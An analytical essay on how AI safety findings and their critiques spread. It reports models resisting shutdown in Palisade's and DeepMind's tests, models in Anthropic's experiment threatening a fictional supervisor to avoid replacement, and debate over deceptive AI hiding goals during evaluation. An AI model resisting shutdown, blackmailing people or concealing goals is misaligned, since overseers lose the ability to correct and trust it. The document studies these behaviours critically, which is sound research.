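Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* asked whether the models were pursuing their own agenda or had misunderstood what they were supposed to do. Rohin Shah, who used to write the Alignment Newsletter, had suggested the investigation. The post came out between Palisade's July report and 25 August.

The DeepMind team could read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before each action. This gave it an advantage over Palisade, which couldn't see the full reasoning of OpenAI's models because OpenAI doesn't show it to users. DeepMind also had an interest in finding a harmless explanation, since Gemini is Google's own model.

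The team built a version of Palisade's test and ran it 1,000 times under each of these conditions:

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning of a shutdown, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
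| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% looks much worse than anything Palisade found for Gemini, mainly because DeepMind used a stricter measure. Palisade counted only successful interference, while DeepMind failed a model for doing anything other than immediately asking for the next problem, including trying to submit its answers early or looking around before complying. The stricter measure also makes the 100% figures more impressive.

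When Gemini failed despite the advance warning, its reasoning always mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of these runs, it also considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. Gemini itself classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample of the results.

The clarified prompt worked on OpenAI's models too. Neither o3 nor o4-mini tried to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs, so the true rate of such attempts is probably below about 0.6%, though only for that prompt in that test.

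DeepMind concluded in its post that ambiguous instructions had caused the resistance. It considered the results better evidence of accident risk, where nobody intends any harm, than of a model with its own agenda. It didn't rule out a mild preference for survival, and it acknowledged that resistance might return in a modified test.

The word "ambiguity" covers more than one problem. The successful prompt stated that shutdown took priority and also told the model to keep asking for problems. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it took this to be the right way to accept a shutdown, so some of the failures were attempts to comply. The experiment doesn't show how much each change helped.

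Palisade's strongest prompt had also put shutdown first, and it's hard to call that wording ambiguous. DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its version of the test and found that they worked less well than its own prompts. DeepMind thought this supported its main point, that behaviour so sensitive to wording reveals little about a model's goals.

DeepMind's test with the replacement warning would have missed a weak preference for survival because it used only a prompt that already produced full compliance. Palisade had added its own warning to a prompt that some models already disobeyed, so its test could detect a smaller effect. Together, the results suggest that such warnings matter mainly when the prompt alone doesn't produce full compliance.

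### Is protecting a task already the problem?

The first commenter on the forum thought DeepMind had missed what made the finding interesting. Safety researchers had long predicted that capable AI systems would avoid shutdown whatever their goal, because a system that is off can't achieve it. They call this instrumental convergence. The commenter thought a model that interferes with a shutdown to finish maths problems fits the prediction exactly, and that if a clearer prompt stops it, that shows only that the model currently gives instructions more weight. The commenter also doubted that developers could write a prompt against every harmful shortcut, and expected more training on long tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning.

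One of the DeepMind authors replied by distinguishing between narrow and general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a shutdown would prevent a model from finishing its current task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override that tendency. The author thought that instruction-following and the narrow kind fully explained Palisade's results. The general kind might still exist, but this test provided no evidence for it.

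The commenter thought the distinction made little difference to the risk. A model could work out in every new session that staying on is useful, and that would make it dangerous even if it had no lasting wish to survive.

The DeepMind author considered this the central point. If people can set a model's goal in each session, they can also tell it that certain limits always come first, which makes the worst outcomes much easier to avoid. A model that carries its own goal from one session to the next would ignore such limits.

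Another reader asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have been enough. The author said no, because the model didn't know the user's intent in such a strange situation. This weakens the reassuring side of the argument, because if general instructions don't work, developers have to anticipate each conflict and specify which side takes priority, as the first commenter had feared.

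A third commenter thought Palisade's instructions had been clear enough, arguing that someone told "if anyone tries to take your pen, let them" before a maths quiz wouldn't hide the pen. A DeepMind author instead compared the test to an escape room. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, players may assume that the puzzle is to get round this. The comparison fits Gemini's reasoning well, but DeepMind had no record of the reasoning of o3, the model that had made the headlines.

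### The peer-reviewed paper

Palisade's researchers published a much larger study in a journal the following year. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) goes through their results by model in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A request in the user's message to comply with shutdowns reduced the resistance rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5.

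Grok 4 was much harder to persuade. The figures below come from Thorstad and News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs with interference |
|---|---|
| No instruction to allow the shutdown | 92.6% |
| Allow the shutdown (user's message) | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task (user's message) | 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over any other instruction (user's message) | 2% |
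| Instruction to allow the shutdown in the system prompt | 97% |

The first four rows support DeepMind's explanation, since clear priorities removed almost all the resistance even in the most resistant model. The last row is harder for DeepMind to explain. Putting an instruction in the system prompt doesn't make it more ambiguous, yet Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey it there. This is a serious practical problem whatever the cause, because companies would normally put a safety rule in the system prompt.

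The new title names the unfinished task, which the July report's title did not, and the abstract says that results depended on the "strength and clarity" of the instruction. Both fit DeepMind's account better than a survival drive. But the abstract doesn't mention DeepMind, and Palisade had already reported in July that the models said they needed to finish their tasks. The evidence that forum criticism led to a correction is therefore weaker here than for Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper, which its authors revised after such criticism. The clearest effect of criticism on Palisade's work came earlier, when objections to the May announcement led Palisade to test clearer prompts.

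Experiments with more realistic tasks suggest that both sides were partly right. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tested seven models with six kinds of shutdown request. When the reason given was that the text budget was running low, some models apparently took the request as pressure to finish quickly, the kind of misunderstanding DeepMind described. But in another run, Kimi, a Chinese model, confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and still delayed shutting down because it had a finished repair to submit, so doubts about who sent the request can't explain the delay.

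### Who used the reply

On the forums themselves, 15 posts and comments had linked to DeepMind's post by March 2026, or 11 if crossposts count once. They included a yearly review of AI safety research, an announcement of new teaching material and a comment on Palisade's own fundraising post. Another group of forum users applied DeepMind's idea to Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which models threatened a fictional supervisor to avoid replacement. Simple warnings did little, but an explicit ranking of goals reduced the harmful behaviour, and more specific rankings worked better.

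A participant in a one-week project organized by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated the central comparison in December 2025, using Palisade's code and its looser measure. With Palisade's prompt, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, below the 23.4% Palisade had reported. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted in another 100 runs. The drop is too large to be luck, although the true rate with those prompts could still be as high as about 3%. The write-up links the two sides of the dispute fairly but wrongly places DeepMind's reply after Palisade's September preprint.

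Thorstad brought the reply into the academic literature. He disputes an argument that today's shutdown resistance points to future AI systems that nobody can stop before they cause a catastrophe. He argues that Palisade's evidence is too thin to support this, because it comes from one harmless task and the serious trouble was mostly with one of the thirteen models. He then cites DeepMind's post, crediting Rajamanoharan and Nanda, as evidence that clearer instructions weaken the result further.

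Thorstad's version of the critique differs slightly from DeepMind's. He attributes the full compliance to telling the models how to shut down, while DeepMind stressed the order of priorities. He also says the replacement warning helped make the request clear, although DeepMind had added it to provoke resistance. DeepMind never tested Grok 4, the model he considers the main problem.

The reply may also have influenced other papers in ways that can't be traced. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites Palisade's paper and cautions that a model's choice to keep running doesn't show that it has a motive to survive. DeepMind made a similar point, but so did several of Palisade's other critics.

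### Six articles published after the reply

Press coverage peaked after DeepMind had replied. In October 2025 Palisade posted an update on X, and The Guardian ran a story about a possible "survival drive" in AI models. Slashdot's *AI Models May Be Developing Their Own 'Survival Drive', Researchers Say* (2025) brought the story to programmers on 25 October and drew 126 comments. ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive* (2025) followed a day later and presented the possibility as fact in its headline.

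Six later articles give some idea of how often readers heard that the instructions might have been unclear. Two mention the possibility only to dismiss it. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (26 October 2025) presents the new prompts as having removed the ambiguity. The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*, which draws on the Guardian story, calls the instructions "unambiguous".

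The other four present it as a possible cause. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* attributes the objection to "some analysts". It also quotes Palisade's reply that neither ambiguity nor survival behaviour could be the whole explanation, and that training had probably taught some models to put tasks before instructions. CleanTechnica attributed the objection to critics, according to a summary Barry sent to a mailing list on 29 October (*AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior*, 2025).

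The last two articles, both from 2026, are Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, in Romanian, and Dnes.bg's *Защо някои ИИ отказват да бъдат спрени*, in Bulgarian. Both summarise an article in The Conversation by the psychologist Peter J. Marshall. They describe an experiment in which resistance disappeared once researchers gave shutdown priority, then a much larger one in which some resistance remained. This two-sentence account of the dispute is fair, but it attributes the first result only to "a recent experiment".

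Four out of six is more than the earlier disputes would suggest, but two of the four retell the same article, and six is too few for a reliable percentage. The objection is also older than DeepMind's post, so Live Science and CleanTechnica may have taken it from someone else. Only the experiment in Marshall's article closely matches DeepMind's.

Some press coverage also obscured details of the evidence. Live Science quotes Palisade's strongest wording and then reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%, so readers could easily conclude that the stronger wording had caused the increase. News Ghana correctly connects the 97% with the system prompt.

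| | Claim: Palisade's finding | Critique: DeepMind's reply |
|---|---|---|
| X | at least 2 posts or threads by Palisade, views not counted (October 2026) | not counted |
| Press | at least 14 articles (October 2026) | not found by name; 2 articles describe a matching result (October 2026) |
| Newsletters and podcasts | not counted | not counted |
| Discussion sites | 126 comments on Slashdot (October 2025) | not counted |
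| Citations | total not counted; at least 2 (October 2026) | total not counted; at least 1 (October 2026) |
| Changes to the original | clearer prompts tested (July 2025); unfinished task named in title (2026) | not found (March 2026) |

Reporters did not cover DeepMind's reply, even though a disagreement between a safety group and one of the largest AI companies would have made a good story. Palisade gave them several occasions to write, with an announcement in May, a preprint in September and an update in October. DeepMind's reply was a single forum post from the summer, at least two months old by the time The Guardian wrote about a survival drive.

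## Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper and its revision after forum criticism

Palisade's second paper fits DeepMind's critique in places, but outsiders can't tell whether the critique influenced it. It is clearer why researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme rewrote their blog post in early 2026, because one of them announced on LessWrong that they had done so in response to criticism there. But people who read only the blog post won't learn that it changed.

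In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked how very capable AI systems will fail. Many alignment researchers worry about an AI that competently pursues a goal nobody intended. An AI could also fail as a "hot mess", making mistakes that don't serve any goal. The team's example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They concluded that future AI may sometimes cause such "industrial accidents" but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. The paper went up on arXiv at the end of January, and a blog post and a thread on Anthropic's X account followed within days.

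### How the measure works

The researchers ran a model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the answers differ from run to run. The team's main measure, now called "error incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance:

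Error incoherence = Variance / (Bias² + Variance)

The score ranges from 0, for a model that makes the same mistake every time, to 1, for a model whose answers are right on average, so that all its error comes from variation among them.

The programming tasks give the simplest example. Automatic tests check the model's code, and each test counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose there is only one test and the model passes it with probability p. Its average result is p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, the failure rate, and dividing the variance by the failure rate leaves p. Three invented models show how odd the results can look:

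| Model passes the test | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 50% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| never | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first model hardly ever fails but scores as almost completely incoherent, while the last one always fails and scores as perfectly coherent. With many tests, the score is the chance that a model which has just failed a test would pass it on another try. It doesn't measure how often the model fails, or how well it sticks to a plan when it succeeds.

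### Longer tasks and larger models

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questionnaires. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took the models longer to answer. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

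Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split these attempts into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer half had more incoherent errors, although its accuracy was about the same.

The results on model size were mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, and the researchers described the rise as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step program for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers took this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

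The remaining evidence on size came from a survey published in 2023 by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers. One group of people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

### RobertM's objections

By 4 February, RobertM had posted a long critique on LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). RobertM wrote that the critique was more rushed and snarky than ideal, but that getting it out soon was important.

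RobertM objected first to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't stick to a plan, but by the paper's definition a superhuman AI that almost never fails could be highly incoherent. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its huge "incoherence" should reassure him that it wouldn't pursue goals contrary to his interests. A commenter who had read the blog post but not the paper recalled a 1976 essay about AI researchers naming something in their software after a human trait and then announcing discoveries about the trait.

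RobertM also thought the abstract was selective about model size. It stressed that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", although in most experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, larger models' errors were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions and slightly more incoherent only on the hardest group.

The first version of RobertM's post had overstated the opposite case, claiming that coherence increased with model size in almost every experiment. David Johnston pointed out in the comments that many of the comparisons were mixed, and RobertM corrected the post. Johnston also noted that Anthropic, in its thread on X, had accurately described the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

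RobertM's most important objection was that the paper's conclusions about future AI wouldn't follow even if its results on model size had been clear. The small networks in the imitation experiment had high bias because they weren't good enough at the task, which has little to do with having the wrong goal. Similarly, the last model in the table above scores 0 whether it can't write the program or is sabotaging the work. When bias falls as models grow, it may only be because they are becoming more competent.

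He added in the comments that an AI hiding its real goals would seem friendly while researchers were measuring it. Its few errors might then be scattered, and the researchers would classify it as a hot mess.

Johnston made the best case for the paper. An AI with powerful general abilities and a wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, because it can work out the best route to that goal. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not this kind of AI. But Johnston thought a well-calibrated summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that far more advanced systems will usually fail from confusion rather than plotting. This seems about right to me, and the blog post claimed much more.

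Another commenter questioned whether scatter is always a sign of confusion, since acting at random is often the best strategy. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and an AI could likewise vary its behaviour from run to run because it is following a good strategy.

RobertM mostly didn't criticize the finding about task length, and wrote that the paper could have honestly reported it. One reader thought the finding was trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but more mistakes don't necessarily mean more incoherence. In the table, the incoherence score falls as the model fails more often, so the researchers needed an experiment to find out what happens on longer tasks.

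### The second critique

*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* criticized the task-length finding, specifically the comparison between shorter and longer attempts at the same question, and did not cover RobertM's argument about words. The critic suggested that a short chain of plausible reasoning can justify only a few of the possible answers, while a longer chain can justify more.

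For example, a multiple-choice question might have one wrong answer that results from a quick slip and two more that result only from a long, subtle mistake. Short attempts that go wrong would all give the same answer, while long ones would be spread across all three wrong answers. The longer attempts would then look more incoherent because of the question's design, even if longer reasoning had no effect on the model's coherence.

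The critic accepted the correlation between longer reasoning and incoherent errors but not the conclusion about the models. The objection is reasonable, though the critic didn't test it. It applies less well to the programming tasks, where the team found the same pattern without a list of answers to choose from. The correlation can still be used to predict whether failures on long tasks will be scattered, but the objection matters more for the claim that thinking longer makes a model incoherent.

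A third, friendlier forum post, *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, accepted the finding but argued that the single score combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy.

### An apology and a defence

One of the researchers replied to RobertM early on, agreed with some of the criticism, and promised to update both the blog post and the paper. They wrote that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

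Sohl-Dickstein later announced that the team had updated the blog post. He said they had put it together much more hastily than the paper, although people would probably spend far more total effort reading the post. He called parts of it sloppy, took the blame and apologized. He also regretted wasting a chance to explain the ideas to a larger audience. He didn't address RobertM's suspicion that a language model had written much of the post.

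But he thought RobertM was wrong about the paper. He counted a positive relationship between intelligence and incoherence in two of three settings, the survey and the imitation experiment, and a mixed one in the third. The third was the only setting that measured real language models of different sizes, so I'd give it more weight than the other two together.

Sohl-Dickstein's broader, more modest claim was that making models more intelligent doesn't consistently make their errors more coherent. The evidence supports this. He called the result on task length "extremely robust" and argued that because smarter models will take on longer tasks, their errors should become more incoherent overall.

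Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that trends measured in small AI systems have often held for much larger ones, and he trusted such measurements more than thought experiments about superintelligence, though he said he didn't expect to convince RobertM of this. RobertM had imagined a model whose small error is almost entirely variance. Sohl-Dickstein thought people would be much better off with that model, because any unwanted goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next.

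He also rejected the charge that the paper ignored deceptive AI, arguing that such an AI would score as biased because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. That is true if the AI acts on its goal during the test. But RobertM was worried about an AI that behaves well during the test, and the reply doesn't cover that case.

RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein came closest to agreement over a mathematical argument in the paper. Hägele and colleagues had written that optimizers, systems that steadily pursue a fixed objective, are "measure zero" among all systems of the same general type, meaning that a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one. RobertM answered with a rebuttal by Claude Opus 4.5, which pointed out that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, and that training doesn't pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein replied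 that Claude was correct and that this was the point, since almost any useful property takes hard work to build in. But if almost every useful property is this rare, the rarity of optimizers can't show whether an AI will learn to pursue goals reliably before or after it learns the right ones.

### What changed in the blog post and the paper

RobertM quoted long passages from the first version of the blog post, which makes it possible to compare them with the current one:

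| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the measure | "incoherence" | mostly "error incoherence" |
| Weight of the results | "evidence" about future failures | "a piece of evidence" |
| First implication | variance dominates on "complex tasks" | variance dominates on "long tasks"; the "most robust finding" |
| Second implication | "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
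| Third implication | "This shifts alignment priorities" | "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking" |
| Fourth implication | "Unpredictability is still dangerous" | limits of the method, including hidden objectives |

Reward hacking means that a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

In the new fourth item, Hägele and colleagues concede part of RobertM's point about deceptive AI. They explain that their method needs a well-defined target, which limits what they can measure about hidden objectives. They dropped a warning that incoherent AI isn't safe AI to make room for this item. RobertM had dismissed the warning as "slop", but it was useful to anyone inclined to read the paper as good news.

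The nuclear plant and the French poetry are still in the post, and so is the prediction about industrial accidents.

The paper changed less. Its current abstract uses "error-incoherence" for the measure, where the first version used "incoherence". The abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, describes models as becoming more incoherent the longer they reason, while the current arXiv abstract describes their failures that way. But the sentence about larger models being more incoherent "in several settings", which RobertM had called selective, is unchanged. The "measure zero" argument also remains, and some headings still use "incoherent" without qualification.

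The date of the revision is less clear. A 12 February copy of the LessWrong thread contains the promise of an update but not Sohl-Dickstein's apology. The third critique, online by 21 March, echoes wording from the revised blog post. The team therefore probably revised the post between those dates, which would mean the first version was up for between one and seven weeks.

In July 2026, the blog post still carried its original date of February 2026 and had no notice of a change. The acknowledgements in both the post and the paper thank eight people for discussions and don't mention RobertM or LessWrong. arXiv keeps old versions of the paper, so readers can compare them and see that the wording changed, but the explanation is in a forum comment that most readers of the blog post won't see.

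### Readers who saw only the first version

The first version spread quickly. The Biggish's *Anthropic research AI failures increasingly incoherent not systematically misaligned* was online by 3 February, and the blog gu-log's *Will AI Fail as a 'Paperclip Maximizer' or a 'Hot Mess'?* (2026) followed a day later. On Hacker News, the post had 172 points eight hours after submission. One commenter there quoted the sentence about larger models and hard problems in its original wording, so these readers were discussing the first version.

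Nobody seems to have published visitor numbers for the blog post, so the share of people who visited before the revision is unknown. Most probably did, because the revision came after the first rush of attention.

Later readers could also find the old text. In April, the ICLR listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* still used plain "incoherence" in its abstract, and a page with the same title on daily.dev, which collects links for programmers, still listed a heading the team had removed. ScienceToStartup, which summarizes papers for entrepreneurs, still showed the old abstract in June.

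Fixing the wording didn't stop people from retelling the claim in a stronger form, either. A late-April newsletter article was headlined *The Smarter AI Gets, the Less You Can Trust It on the Hard Stuff*. But Hägele and colleagues had found that larger models make fewer errors, with the fastest improvement on the hardest questions. The headline reflects a confusion between how often a model fails and how scattered its failures are, which the revision was meant to prevent. The subtitle of the Heliox podcast episode *The Comfort of Chaos* promises an explanation of why the smartest AI "will always be a mess", which the mixed results on model size don't support.

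RobertM's post had a much smaller audience outside the forum. One of LessWrong's narration feeds carried it within days. The clearest sign of wider reach is Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Says AI Is Too Stupid to Be Dangerous. Critics Disagree* (2026), published on a small website on 20 February. It said that alignment researchers thought the paper taught exactly the wrong lesson. The first half of its headline is the misreading that the deleted warning might have discouraged.

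Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* brought doubts about the claim to people who work on regulation. It warned that the claim was about to enter discussions of AI governance and deserved closer scrutiny. The forum critiques may have reached these readers indirectly through this article, but a policy writer could easily have developed the same doubts independently.

| | Claim: the "Hot Mess" paper | Critique: RobertM's post |
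|---|---|---|
| X | 1 thread by Anthropic, views not counted (October 2026) | not counted |
| Press | at least 3 articles, mostly on small sites (October 2026) | at least 1 article reporting researchers' objections (February 2026) |
| Newsletters and podcasts | at least 1 newsletter and 1 podcast (October 2026) | 1 narration (February 2026) |
| Discussion sites | 172 points on Hacker News after 8 hours (early 2026) | not found (October 2026) |
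| Citations | not counted | not counted |
| Changes to the original | blog post reworded, measure renamed in the paper (July 2026) | claim about model size softened (February 2026) |

A dated note on the blog post about the changes, like the marked edits in AI 2027's timeline supplement, would have helped people who came back to check a quotation. But to reach people who had seen the claim only on X, Anthropic would have had to post the correction there too, from the account that announced the paper.

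## How far corrections travel in other sciences, and how the forums could be counted

Six disputes can show how a critique spreads, but not how often one reaches as many people as its target. Nobody seems to have published a count of this for LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Evidence is also thin for machine learning in general. In *Position*, a paper proposing a new track at machine learning conferences, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) rely partly on anecdotes because they found little peer-reviewed research on critiques of published work. Researchers have counted what happens after someone challenges a result in physics, fisheries science, psychology and economics, and their figures give a rough idea of what to expect.

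### Rebuttals in journals

The largest of these counts covers "critical letters", short papers that journals publish to criticize other papers. Editors or referees usually check them first, and the criticized authors often publish a reply. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, collected more than 3,000 letters from Nature, Science, PNAS and the Physical Review journals. For the three general journals, about 10% of the papers that cited a criticized paper in the first few years also cited the letter. For the physics journals, the share was about 15%. Both shares fell later.

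Chen and colleagues also paired each criticized paper with one that had received no letter. Both papers in a pair came from the same journal, field and period and had about the same number of citations when the letter appeared. Over the next three years, citations to both kinds of paper grew at about the same rate in four of the five groups of journals. In the fifth, citations to the criticized papers grew slightly faster.

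Chen and colleagues think most researchers never saw the letters. Papers that cited both a letter and its target tended to be closer in subject to the target than papers that cited only the target. The letters also got far fewer tweets and news mentions than their targets. This explanation is plausible, but nobody recorded who had read the letters, so researchers may instead have read them and not been persuaded. The figure for PNAS may also be a little too low, because only 65% of the PNAS letters the team sampled were real criticism.

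An older and much smaller study gives a starker picture. Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn followed seven widely cited fisheries papers that other researchers had rebutted. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), the seven papers had 2,982 citations and their 24 rebuttals had 323. The size of the gap depends on how you calculate it:

| Comparison | Originals | Rebuttals | Ratio |
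|---|---|---|---|
| All citations | 2,982 | 323 | 9 to 1 |
| Citations per paper | 426 | 13 | 32 to 1 |
| Citations per paper per year | not given | not given | 17 to 1 |

The last ratio, which F1000 quotes from the study, is the fairest because a rebuttal is always newer than the paper it criticizes. But the sample is unusual because all seven papers had appeared in Nature or Science, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on?* (2011) pointed out. Two of the study's three authors had also written rebuttals of a famous fisheries paper, so they had reason to care whether rebuttals were read.

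That famous paper, by Boris Worm and colleagues, appeared in Science in 2006. It mostly covered how species loss harms the oceans, but the press release stressed a projection that all the seafood then being fished would collapse by 2048. Ten rebuttals followed. Branch (2013), in *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, examined how 664 later papers cited it and found that only 11% mentioned the 2048 projection. Worm and his co-authors mentioned the projection in only one of the 55 papers in which they cited their own work.

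A plain citation count would not have shown this. Citations to the paper kept rising, and Branch reports that the rebuttals had virtually no effect on them, but most researchers who cited it used the parts nobody had disputed. The projection persisted most in work far from the field, appearing in 18% of citing papers from outside biology, conservation, fisheries and policy, including some in business and religion journals. Chen and colleagues' letters were likewise least likely to reach distant fields.

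Hilborn, who had written three of the ten rebuttals, met Worm for a radio interview, and the two decided to work together. They and about 20 other scientists compiled new data and published an assessment of the world's fisheries. The assessment probably did more to settle the dispute than the ten rebuttals, but a count that compared only the paper with its rebuttals would leave it out.

### Failed replications

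A failed replication is a stronger challenge than a letter, because someone has repeated the experiment and not found the effect. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) looked at 80 papers from psychology journals, economics journals, *Nature* and *Science* that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate had been getting about 16 more citations a year than the ones that succeeded, and publishing the failures didn't change this. In a sample of later citations to the failed papers, only 12% acknowledged that the replication had failed.

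The gap existed before anyone repeated the experiments, so the failed replications can't have caused it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to surprising results, which then attract more citations, though they couldn't test this. If they are right, the claims most in need of correction also tend to be cited more before anyone corrects them.

*The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* covers 95 replications in psychology and also reports little sign that researchers changed what they cited. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, by Ankel-Peters and Fiala, examines replications that the American Economic Review published as comments between 2010 and 2020. Few papers cited the comments, and the original papers lost no citations even when the comment showed substantive problems.

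In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (2021), Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues chose four cases in psychology where the correction should have been hard to ignore. In each case, many laboratories had jointly repeated a small study, using 23 to 211 times as many participants, and found almost no effect. Hardwicke and colleagues read 604 articles that cited the original studies and classified the citations as favourable, unfavourable or neutral.

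After replication, the share of citations that were favourable fell from 88% to 78% for a study claiming that holding a smile makes cartoons seem funnier, and from 79% to 77% for the best-known study of "ego depletion", the idea that using willpower temporarily exhausts it. By 2019, 41% of articles citing the smile study also cited its replication, compared with 18% for the ego-depletion study. Among articles that cited both the original and the replication and still favoured the original, about half gave a reason, so they at least responded to the critique, and some of their reasons may be good.

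At a reviewer's request, the team also counted citations to the replications themselves:

| Original study | Citations to original | Citations to replication | Articles citing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego depletion, 1998 | 1,974 | 258 | 136 |
| Facial feedback (smiling) | 708 | 80 | 36 |
| Money priming | 57 | 316 | 12 |
| Flag priming | 54 | 316 | 15 |
| Ego depletion, 2014 | 36 | 258 | 22 |

In the last three rows, the correction has several times as many citations as the original, but these totals don't show whether it reached the people who cite the original. The 316 citations are to a project that repeated 13 different studies, and only 12 of the citing articles also cited the money study. A critique can likewise become famous for another reason, such as its method or author, without reaching the people who rely on the claim.

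The 2014 ego-depletion study is the exception, since more than 88% of later articles citing it also cited the replication. The replicating laboratories had used a version of that study's procedure, so anyone interested in the procedure would probably have come across both papers.

### Retractions and public attention

Citations show what researchers noticed, but most outside readers of AI claims aren't researchers. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* (Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis, 2021) compared retracted articles with their retraction notices. It used the Altmetric Attention Score, which combines news and social media mentions, and called an article popular if it scored above 20.

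| Measure | Original ahead | Notice ahead | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score, all 3,097 articles | 1,056 | 1,016 | 1,025 |
| Attention score, 168 popular articles | 156 | 12 | 0 |
| Citations, 3,008 articles | 2,393 | 122 | 493 |

Retraction notices get as much attention as the articles they correct in the first row's sample, but almost never do in the second's. The first row consists mainly of articles that hardly anyone noticed, with a median score of 0.5, which a notice can easily match. It also counts one much-discussed notice 103 times, because that notice retracted 103 articles at once. The second row includes only articles with high scores, so a notice with an ordinary score would fall below its article. Even so, 59 of the 168 popular articles had a notice that also scored above 20, which is better than one would expect from the citation figures.

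Some of the attention to the popular articles may have come from their retraction. Serghiou and colleagues could check the tweets about eight articles that were already popular before they were retracted. The median was 17 tweets before the retraction and two afterwards. An article about branding school lunches was an exception, with 743 uncritical tweets after its retraction. Almost all of them were copies of one sentence about stickers making children choose fruit over cookies.

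In Serghiou and colleagues' data, the median delay before retraction was 457 days. According to *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), attention to a paper has often run out by the time it is retracted. Total attention also doesn't show who is interested in a paper. *Online Engagement with Retracted Articles* (2022) reports that retracted articles get more attention on Twitter than other articles, but that the difference varies a lot between types of user.

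The studies disagree most clearly about whether corrections reduce citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy point to earlier research showing that retracted papers are cited significantly less, whereas letters and failed replications seem to have little or no effect. This makes sense, because a retraction withdraws the paper, while a letter gives one side of an argument that readers still have to weigh.

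A forum post has even less authority than a letter. No editor has checked it, and it doesn't appear in the journal that published the claim. Chen and colleagues chose prestigious journals because they expected letters there to have the best chance of being seen, so 10% to 15% is probably closer to a ceiling for forum critiques than to an average. The rate was higher in the sample of four papers citing CCS, but four papers about the same narrow problem are weak evidence.

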